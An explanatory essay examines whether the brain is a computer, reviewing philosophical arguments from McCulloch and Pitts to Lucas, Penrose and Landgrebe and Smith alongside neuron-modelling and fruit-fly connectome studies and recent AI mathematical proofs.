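To claim that the brain is a computer is to claim that human thinking is computation carried out by the brain. How strong the claim is depends on what "computation" means. Serious defenders usually mean that the brain carries out algorithms, or only that it processes information, not that it is built like a laptop. Neither version follows from the fact that a computer could simulate a brain, because computers can also simulate storms, and that doesn't make storms computers.

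### From neurons to logic

*Computation vs Information Processing* traces the claim to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts used Turing's notion of computation to describe the brain. They treated a neuron as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be on, and "or" if it needs only one. An input that stops the neuron from turning on supplies "not". You can build "one or the other but not both" from an "or" neuron, an "and" neuron, and a third neuron that turns on when the "or" neuron is on and the "and" neuron is off. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such switches can compute any logical function.

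Computer designers soon borrowed from this theory of the brain. The mathematician John von Neumann adopted McCulloch and Pitts's notation in an influential paper on the design of digital computers, and Turing was using the notation by 1946, according to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*.

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states of a Turing machine. On this view, a state is a pain because of what causes it and what it leads to, so a creature made of different material could have the same pain. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, added that thinking is manipulating symbols. If your brain contains the sentences "if it's raining, the street is wet" and "it's raining", a process that responds only to their shapes can produce "the street is wet". This became known as the computational theory of mind. Rival theorists later replaced the sentences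 with patterns of activity in networks of simple units. These networks are the ancestors of today's LLMs.

Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who counts the first language models as AGI, defends a broad version of the theory. He told MIT's Poggio Lab that he had long expected some arrangement of artificial neural networks to do what brains do, because such networks can approximate almost any function. He also holds that life itself is computational. In one experiment, his team repeatedly paired short strings of random bytes from a pool of thousands and ran them as programs that could rewrite each other. Programs that copied themselves emerged. The result is striking, but the experiment started with a world that already ran programs, so we can't learn from it whether chemistry runs them too.

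### Does a wall compute?

Putnam later rejected his own theory. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that on a loose definition of computing, every ordinary object carries out every simple program.

For example, suppose a program does nothing except alternate between two states, A and B, once a minute. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over four minutes the rock passes through four different physical states, which we can number 1 to 4. If we define A as "state 1 or state 3" and B as "state 2 or state 4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so it has run the program. Under other definitions, it has run other programs too.

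The philosopher John Searle made the same point about the wall behind his desk. He argued that the wall contains so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. If that is enough for the wall to run WordStar, then the brain is a computer only in the sense that a wall is.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that running a program involves more than going through the right sequence of states. A calculator running an addition program shows 5 when you press 2 + 3, and it would have shown 9 if you had pressed 4 + 5. We labeled the rock's states after watching it, and we can't tell from those labels what it would have done from a different starting point.

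Chalmers admitted that this requirement wasn't quite enough. A rock containing a clock and a dial would meet it for any simple program that takes no input, because each setting of the dial could stand for a different starting point. So he also required the parts of the program to match separate parts of the object. If a program stores ten numbers, the object needs ten separate places to keep them, and these must affect one another in the way the program specifies. A wall could have the arrangement WordStar needs only by an astronomically unlikely coincidence.

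Chalmers accepted that everything computes something. A rock, for example, carries out a program with only one state. But few objects carry out complicated programs, and it takes research to find out which ones do. So to call the brain a computer in an interesting sense is to claim that it carries out the particular computations that thinking requires, and this claim could turn out to be false.

### Neither digital nor analog

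If the brain computes, it may do so in its own way. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar defend the weak claim that neural processes are computations in a generic sense. Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Piccinini explains in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021) that the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of spikes, and signals in many other materials could share those features. Stomach acid, by contrast, breaks down food because of its chemistry, so a process that copied only the rhythm of digestion would not digest anything.

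Piccinini and Bahar then argue that this computation is neither digital nor analog. A digital computer works on strings of digits, such as 0110, each clearly belonging to one of a few types. An analog computer, like some machines used to solve equations in Turing's time, works on quantities that vary continuously. A train of spikes isn't continuous, because each spike is a separate event. It isn't a string of digits either, because the rate of firing can rise or fall by degrees, and a slightly higher rate is not a different digit. They conclude that neuroscience needs its own mathematics of computation, and that theories of thinking based on other kinds of computation need to be replaced or reinterpreted.

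Piccinini later wrote in *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* that he knew of no refutation of this argument. Some philosophers use "analog" more broadly, for any signal whose size varies with what it represents. An hourglass is analog in that sense even though sand comes in grains, and a firing rate might be too. But these philosophers also doubt that the brain is digital, so the disagreement is largely about what to call the alternative.

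This counts against the idea that neurons are logic switches, and against any theory in which the brain literally manipulates strings of symbols. It does not count against the broad claim that the brain processes information.

### Metaphors, organs and programs

Critics of the broad claim often begin with the history of comparing the brain to technology. Becker mentioned hydraulic systems and telephone networks, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he quotes Brooks, who adds later examples. When Brooks was a teenager, people compared the brain to an electronic computer, and later to a massively parallel one. A few years before he wrote this in 2008, someone asked him whether the brain was just like the World Wide Web. Brooks sees no reason to expect the latest comparison to last, since none of the earlier ones did.

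The pattern should make us suspicious, but the older comparisons had some merit. Nerves do carry signals over a distance, as telephone lines do. McCulloch and Pitts published the theory of the brain as a computer before engineers had finished ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, so the theory didn't begin as a response to an impressive new machine. Brooks concludes only that the brain is unlikely to be equivalent to "current digital computing", a conclusion Piccinini and Bahar would accept.

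The zoologist Matthew Cobb sees little reason to think that the brain works like a machine, because nobody designed it and it has evolved for more than 500 million years. That isn't enough to establish his conclusion, since the heart also evolved and is literally a pump. Cobb's more specific argument is that engineers keep the parts of a machine separate so that they can understand and replace them, whereas evolved parts need not be separate. His example is the brain's storage capacity. You can calculate a disk's capacity because it has a fixed number of places, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. A brain keeps changing the number and strength of its synapses, and hormones and other chemicals also affect how it works, so it isn't clear what you should count.

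Cobb doesn't want to ban the comparison, and he thinks each metaphor has helped researchers design new experiments. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta takes a similar view. *Your Brain Is Like a Computer* treats the comparison as an analogy that researchers draw for their own purposes, and denies that they are discovering an algorithm that the brain and a machine literally share.

Brette's objection is more radical. In *Brains as Computers*, he defines a computer as a programmable thing and asks who programs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought that the mind was separate from the brain and programmed it, but most neuroscientists don't believe this. They may say that evolution programs the brain. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Brette replies that genes don't contain a list of synapses and that natural selection has no goal. They may also say that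 the brain programs itself by learning. But learning follows its own rules and can't install just any program, so a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

He makes a similar reply to anyone who relies on McCulloch and Pitts's result. Their networks can compute any logical function only if somebody sets the connections. A heap of transistors could also compute anything if somebody wired it correctly, but that doesn't make the heap a computer.

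Brette also thinks the comparison seems illuminating partly because it is circular. We say that a computer has a "memory" because people remember things, and then we explain human memory by saying that the brain stores information like a computer.

Brette is right that a brain isn't programmable in the way a laptop is, but it could still compute. The chip in a simple pocket calculator does a fixed set of sums and can't be programmed to do anything else, yet it computes. Brette says this is why discussions usually focus on whether the brain computes, but he objects that people rarely explain what they mean by that. When researchers say that the brain "computes" where a sound came from, they might mean that it follows an algorithm, that it produces a representation of the location, or merely that we can tell where the sound came from.

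### A steam engine and a fly ball

Something can behave regularly without following an algorithm. The planets move according to laws, for example, but they don't work through a list of steps. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* contrasts a row of dominoes with a tent. When pushed, the dominoes fall one after another, a bit like the steps of an algorithm, while the tent shifts all at once. Physics can predict how the tent will move, but there are no separate steps to list.

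The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a better-known example in 1995. An eighteenth-century steam engine had to turn at a steady speed even when the load on it changed. You could solve this problem with an algorithm: measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and start again. James Watt's governor did none of this. It was a spindle, turned by the engine, with two hinged arms that had a heavy ball at each end. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outward, and a linkage attached to the arms closed the valve. When it slowed down, they dropped and opened the valve. Van Gelder described the arms with one equation:

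θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g ÷ l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, n is a gearing constant, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r is friction. The first term pushes the balls outward, the second pulls them down, and the third damps the motion. The arm angle and engine speed continuously affect each other, so the governor has no separate steps of measuring and then calculating. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might work this way.

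It might be, but the governor is a less clear example than it seems. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the valve uses the angle as a guide to the speed. If Bechtel is right, the governor processes information without following an algorithm. It is then stronger evidence against the claim that intelligent control requires an algorithm than against the broad claim.

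A baseball fielder poses a similar problem. You might think that to catch a fly ball he has to estimate its speed and angle and calculate where it will land. There is an easier way, which the physicist Seville Chapman described in 1968. Suppose that the ball is coming straight toward the fielder, that he is standing exactly where it will land, and that we can ignore air resistance. If the ball's horizontal speed is v and it will be in the air for T seconds, then after t seconds:

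height = ½ g t (T − t)

distance from the fielder = v (T − t)

The tangent of the angle at which he looks up is height divided by distance. The factor (T − t) cancels, leaving gt ÷ 2v, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If v is 20 meters per second and g is roughly 10, it rises by 0.25 every second. If the ball will pass over his head, the tangent rises faster and faster, and he should run back. If the ball will drop in front of him, the rise slows, and he should run forward. By running so that the rise stays steady, he reaches the right place without knowing where it is.

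Experiments suggest that fielders use strategies of this general kind, although researchers disagree about the details. The fielder's running and the ball's motion replace a calculation that would otherwise be needed. Such examples are central to *embodied cognition*, the field behind Becker's premise about bodies.

But his brain still has to detect whether the rise is speeding up and adjust his legs accordingly. An engineer could program a robot to follow this rule in a few lines of code. The example counts against one theory of what the brain computes, that it models the ball's flight and solves the equations, but it doesn't show that the brain computes nothing.

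### Are the two sides arguing about the same thing?

In 2022 Blake Richards, a neuroscientist, and Timothy Lillicrap, an AI researcher at DeepMind, argued that the dispute was a confusion about the word "computer". According to them, computer scientists use the word for any physical system that could in principle compute anything an algorithm can compute, including systems made of DNA or quantum bits that don't resemble laptops. The brain meets this definition, since a person with a pencil and enough paper and time can work through any program by hand. Networks of real neurons can also presumably do whatever artificial ones can.

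Outside computer science, people tend to use "computer" to mean a machine that takes in symbols, processes them one step at a time and puts out an answer. Brains, by contrast, do a huge number of things at once, spread information over many cells, and constantly act on the world that supplies their next input. Richards and Lillicrap concluded that the brain is literally a computer in the computer science sense but very unlike one in the everyday sense, and that scientists should say which sense they mean.

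This explains much of the disagreement. Becker contrasts the brain with a machine that has a central processor and a separate memory, but Richards and Lillicrap also deny that the brain is such a machine.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. In his reply, *Brains as Computers*, Brette objects that the phrase "can in theory" hides the need for a program, and he returns to his example of the heap of components. This objection doesn't apply to the pencil-and-paper argument, because a person will follow a list of instructions if you give them one. Brette accepts that an educated person can be a computer in this way. But being able to follow an algorithm doesn't mean that a person is following one when they recognize a friend or lose their temper. After we settle the definitions, we still face a factual question about how ordinary perception, memory and thought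 work.

Some philosophers claim to have proved that no algorithm could match the human mind. Any other evidence about whether the brain is a computer has to come from neuroscience.

### How complicated is one neuron?

McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron as a single switch. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how much this simplifies a real neuron by asking how big an artificial network must be to imitate one.

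An artificial network with a single hidden unit almost perfectly imitated a standard simplified neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The second test used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, based on one from a rat. The simulated cell had branches, many kinds of electrical channel, and synapses all over it. An artificial network received the same incoming spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire.

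This time the researchers needed seven layers of 128 units each. Given one moment when the cell fired and one when it didn't, the network rated the first as more likely to contain a spike about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The final version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, puts the total at about 600 to 900 artificial neurons.

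Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses whose response depends on the voltage around them, so neighboring synapses affect one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel had already found in 2003 that imitating a pyramidal neuron took at least two layers, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*. However, studies of that period tried to match only the average firing rate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that simulated human neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones.

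But the number of layers depends partly on the type of network. The network of Beniaguev and colleagues had about 10 million adjustable numbers. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with a small set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, as many quantities in a real cell do. It matched the same simulated neuron with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, and a variant that grouped neighboring synapses needed only about 8,000. So the figure of five to eight layers reflects both how complicated the neuron is and how poorly an ordinary deep network suits the task.

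These studies refute the idea that a neuron is a simple switch, and they cast doubt on any estimate of the brain's computing power that treats it as one. They fit the view that neurons process information, and suggest that a single cell processes more than McCulloch and Pitts imagined. But they can't show that living neurons compute. The network imitated a simulation, which was already a set of equations running on a computer, so we would expect another program to be able to reproduce the results. A network could also learn to predict how Brette's tent will flap, but that wouldn't show that the tent computes.

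### Chemicals and glia

The simulated neuron also left out a lot of chemistry. *Neuromodulators*, such as dopamine and serotonin, can spread beyond a single synapse and change how a whole circuit behaves. One of the best-studied of these circuits is a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder and other researchers have shown that the same neurons, with the same connections, produce different rhythms depending on which modulators are present.

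Scientists once thought that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, merely supported the neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put young zebrafish in a virtual reality where swimming no longer moved them forward. The fish tried harder for a while and then gave up. Signals in certain glial cells built up with each failed attempt, and the fish stopped when the signals got high enough. When the researchers disabled these cells, the fish were much less likely to give up.

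Findings like these weaken the idea that the wiring between neurons is the brain's program, but not the broad claim. The zebrafish findings arguably support that claim, because a cell that keeps a running count of failures and triggers a change in behavior is processing information, whether or not it is a neuron.

### The worm that nobody can simulate

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate the worm for more than a decade, but no simulation yet does everything the worm does. This suggests that a wiring map can't be run the way a program listing can.

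Part of the reason is that the map shows which neurons touch but mostly doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. The worm's neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) note in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* that when researchers recorded how activity spreads through living worms, the anatomy alone predicted it poorly.

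Our failure to simulate the worm's nervous system is weak evidence that it doesn't compute. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip from an early home computer while it ran games such as Donkey Kong. They had its complete wiring diagram, could record from every transistor, and could disable transistors one at a time to see which games stopped working. They still couldn't work out how the chip processed information, although it was certainly a computer.

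### What the fly models can do

Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. In October 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published a map of the 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections in an adult fly's brain, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model of about 127,400 neurons, all of the same simple threshold type. They took the strength of each connection from the map and the neurons' electrical properties from earlier studies. Software predicted which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. That left only one number to adjust, the effect of a single synapse.

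Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons sent activity through the network to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. This happened in every run. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, it happened in only one run out of 100, so the details of the wiring evidently matter.

The model also predicted that a certain group of taste neurons makes feeding less likely, but can't stop it completely when the sugar is strong. Biologists had suspected instead that these neurons attract flies to food. The researchers then used light to activate the same neurons in real flies, and the flies behaved as the model had predicted.

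Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with their experiments. This figure slightly overstates the model's success. One experiment tested which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and only 14 did. The model got 101 of the 106 right (95%), but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right (87%). The model still did far better than chance, identifying 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Without that experiment, its overall accuracy was 84%.

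A second model from 2024 covers the fly's visual system and can predict the behavior of individual neurons, according to Michigan Public's *AI met fruit fly, and a better brain model emerged* (2024).

These results are some of the best evidence so far for the broad claim. If a model can leave out the shape of each neuron and nearly all its chemistry, keep the pattern of connections, and still predict what a fly will do, then that pattern explains much of the fly's behavior, and the same pattern could exist in another material. That is close to what Piccinini means by computation. The results don't show that the fly's brain follows an algorithm, because its neurons might obey laws without working through steps, as the planets do. They also cover only feeding and grooming. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly where neuromodulators matter, and one of its failures involved a neuron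 that seems to signal with these chemicals.

In early 2026 the startup Eon Systems went much further and announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a flickering image of its brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Eon ran the model of Shiu and colleagues for 15 milliseconds at a time, read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons, and translated it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". A separate program, already able to walk and groom, then moved the body. Eon didn't simulate any of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinate a real fly's legs. A short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" would have produced much the same video.

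Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that such a video proves little. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected a simulation of the *worm's* nervous system to a virtual fly's body and successfully trained the combination to walk. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

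Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested checking whether a randomly connected brain could produce the same behavior. Shiu's study had included a similar test with shuffled connections. But Eon hadn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its fly was more accurate than a random network.

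## Is there a proof that no computer can match the human mind?

Experiments on neurons and flies can give evidence for or against the idea that brains compute, but a proof would settle whether a computer could match them. Several people think they have one. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from logic, Iris van Rooij and colleagues from the theory of how long computations take, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith from the mathematics of complex systems, and Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman from biology.

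### Gödel's theorem from scratch

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

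In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. He did this by encoding statements as numbers. For example, suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and the symbol "=" has the code 2. We can encode "0 = 0" by raising the first three prime numbers to the powers 1, 2 and 1 and multiplying the results, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Facts about statements then become facts about numbers. That this statement begins with "0" becomes the fact that 90 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Similarly, "this list of statements is a proof of that statement" becomes a complicated fact about two numbers, so a system for arithmetic can also prove things about its own proofs.

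Gödel used this method to construct, for any such system F, a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

We could add G to the axioms, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence. Gödel also proved a second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

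### Lucas's argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that people aren't machines:

1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic follows fixed rules from fixed assumptions, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, the machine can't produce the system's Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
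4. So the mathematician isn't that machine, and the same argument works against any other machine.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas as saying that the mind only has to be "one respect better" than a machine to be different from it. He didn't claim that people are better than machines at mathematics in general.

The problem with this argument is its claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel showed only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it is highly implausible that people can always tell whether a system is consistent, and there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.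 Even great logicians have been wrong about consistency. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorem wouldn't apply to a system he had devised, but two other logicians later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

If the machine is supposed to be an exact copy of the mathematician's mind, she has to know that her reasoning is consistent. Lucas replied that people try to get rid of contradictions when they notice them, while an inconsistent machine would output any statement. But people can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, and a programmer can write software that discards a statement when it detects a contradiction.

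The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. To construct their own Gödel sentence, they would need a complete description of the rules they reason by, and these might be too complicated for them to understand. Modern AI makes this easier to believe. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that nobody can look at the numbers inside a chess-playing neural network and explain what insight lets it beat people. We may never be able to explain our own reasoning if we can't explain that of a network we built.

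### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound too. If I add the assumption that I am F, I get a slightly bigger system, F′, which must also be sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though by assumption it captures my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

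Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is "I know that my reasoning is sound". The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave an example that casts doubt on that step. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it for 11 years. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only their "unassailable" beliefs need to be sound, but Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable in 1880.

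Penrose's argument also needs new physics. A quantum computer can solve some problems faster than a laptop, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute eventually. So Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on undiscovered, non-computable physics at work in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Critics doubt that delicate quantum effects could influence neurons in a warm brain.

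In 1951, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorems didn't rule out the second.

### What the AI proofs of 2026 do and don't show

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code". In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The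 computer-checkable version is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

None of this refutes Lucas's argument. Both results have versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Lean is based on a formal system with its own Gödel sentence. A machine could prove every theorem mathematicians have ever cared about and still be unable to prove that sentence.

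But the results undermine an intuition that makes the argument attractive, that a mathematical discovery requires a flash of insight no computer could have. Someone who agrees with Penrose could reply that the AI found proofs without understanding them, but Aaronson wrote the day after OpenAI's release that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by people yet either. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that these don't. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't help Penrose, because if a machine can find a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without understanding, an AI may need less understanding than he thought.

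*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others within days. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Gödel's theorem applies to machines whose output is consistent, and nobody can guarantee that of a machine that makes mistakes. Lucas's argument therefore applies no better to a fallible AI mathematician than to a fallible human one.

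### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued for a different kind of limit. They accept that thinking may be computation and that a program for it may exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find the program by learning from data about people, because the learning would take far too long.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation and what a person did in it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out her task. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

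chance of acceptable behavior ≥ (number of acceptable behaviors ÷ number of possible behaviors) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, which is 5% if 5 out of 100 possible behaviors are acceptable in every situation. The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as the descriptions of situations get longer. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time. This is a very low standard for human-like behavior, so it would be remarkable if nobody could meet it.

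Van Rooij and colleagues call the task intractable, which roughly means that the time any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. For example, if each extra bit doubled the number of steps, a 100-bit input would require about 10³⁰ steps.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled "yes" or "no", and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which. Computer scientists have strong reasons to believe that no fast method can always do this. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, she would know that a perfect program existed. So van Rooij and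 colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replies that this works only if her method can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate. But the method only needs to learn from data about people, whose behavior isn't arbitrary. A person playing chess makes legal moves, for instance, and a person writing a letter mostly follows the rules of grammar. The proof doesn't take such patterns into account, so it doesn't rule out a method that uses them to learn from human behavior.

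Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of labeled photographs. The same proof would then imply that a computer can't learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

One possible defense is that people can follow any algorithm, so data about people could contain patterns as hard as any in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. The patterns may be easier to learn if the data includes what people write down, and if it doesn't, the task may be impossible but uninteresting. For example, no learner could predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but people without the key can't either.

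Van Rooij and colleagues also say that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they made it easier in some ways but may have made it much harder by allowing arbitrary data. Some methods also work much better on some data than on other data, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem, so a proof about human data would have to describe that data mathematically, which nobody has done. Guerzhoy claims only to have shown that the question is still open, not that human behavior is easy to learn.

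### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument is roughly this:

1. To build AGI, we would have to write software that emulates the human mind and brain.
2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematics can model complex systems well enough.
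4. So AGI is impossible.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) bases the claim about mathematics on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. The paper's example of a process that is not ergodic is a gamble in which a fair coin decides, each round, whether a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about half the time, and one win and one loss multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

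So averages from past data can be a very poor guide to what will happen to an individual. Landgrebe and Smith argue that past data is an even worse guide to human life, because new situations keep arising that don't resemble the old ones. Machine learning has mathematical guarantees only if the future resembles the training data, so they conclude that it can't produce general intelligence.

The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith admit that real complex systems are different, so they need a further reason to think that nobody can model them. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail, since people manage without a guarantee that their experience will prepare them for the future.

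In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, grants that perhaps no *known* mathematics can fully model a complex system. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that no *possible* mathematics could, and for that they would need a proof like Turing's about programs that never stop. Instead, they cite famous physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible. Rapaport replies that before Newton and Leibniz, physicists might have ruled out calculus in the same way.

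Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than people would be good enough. We also build steam engines without being able to predict the turbulence inside them. People themselves have only a partial model of the world, and Rapaport thinks this helps, because anyone who paid attention to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Still, he thought chatbots only appeared to understand language.

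In their 2026 reply to other critics, Landgrebe and Smith argue that we can never get the right equations and starting conditions for a brain, since it has about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that a complex system's behavior would be uncomputable if we had both, which is an important concession. Their argument is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of someone's brain. But an AI developer doesn't need to copy any particular brain, just as an aircraft designer doesn't need to copy a particular bird.

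They also predict that AI will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols that weren't in its training data. Their paper is dated October 9, three days after OpenAI released its mathematical results. A proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data, so those results count against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics has strict rules, unlike a conversation or a busy street, but that would make their prediction much narrower.

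### Can an algorithm find a new use for a screwdriver?

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that living things can do something no algorithm can. Kauffman likes the example of a screwdriver, which you can use to turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, if you tie it to a stick, spear a fish. There seems to be no complete list of its uses, and you can't deduce the next use from the earlier ones. Body parts also gain new uses through evolution, as when the lungs of some early fish became swim bladders, which control how high a fish floats in the water.

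Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman call such opportunities affordances. They argue that an organism notices them because it has goals of its own, starting with staying alive. An algorithm works with symbols and rules that somebody fixed beforehand, so it can find only the uses that these already allow. If general intelligence requires finding truly new uses, no algorithm can have it.

A person can find a new use for a screwdriver without a list of all its uses, which may be impossible to write in advance. If she wants to wedge a door, she needs something thin and rigid, and she notices the screwdriver. A program could also wait until it had a problem and then search for an object with the right properties.

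A fixed set of symbols doesn't prevent novelty either. The 26 letters of the alphabet are enough to describe inventions that nobody has thought of yet. A simple program could print every possible paragraph of a given length, and the output would include many new uses for screwdrivers along with the nonsense. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would need to show that no algorithm can do the harder task of recognizing the good ones, and the length of the list doesn't show this. A robot could test an idea, such as using a screwdriver to hold a door open, by trying it.

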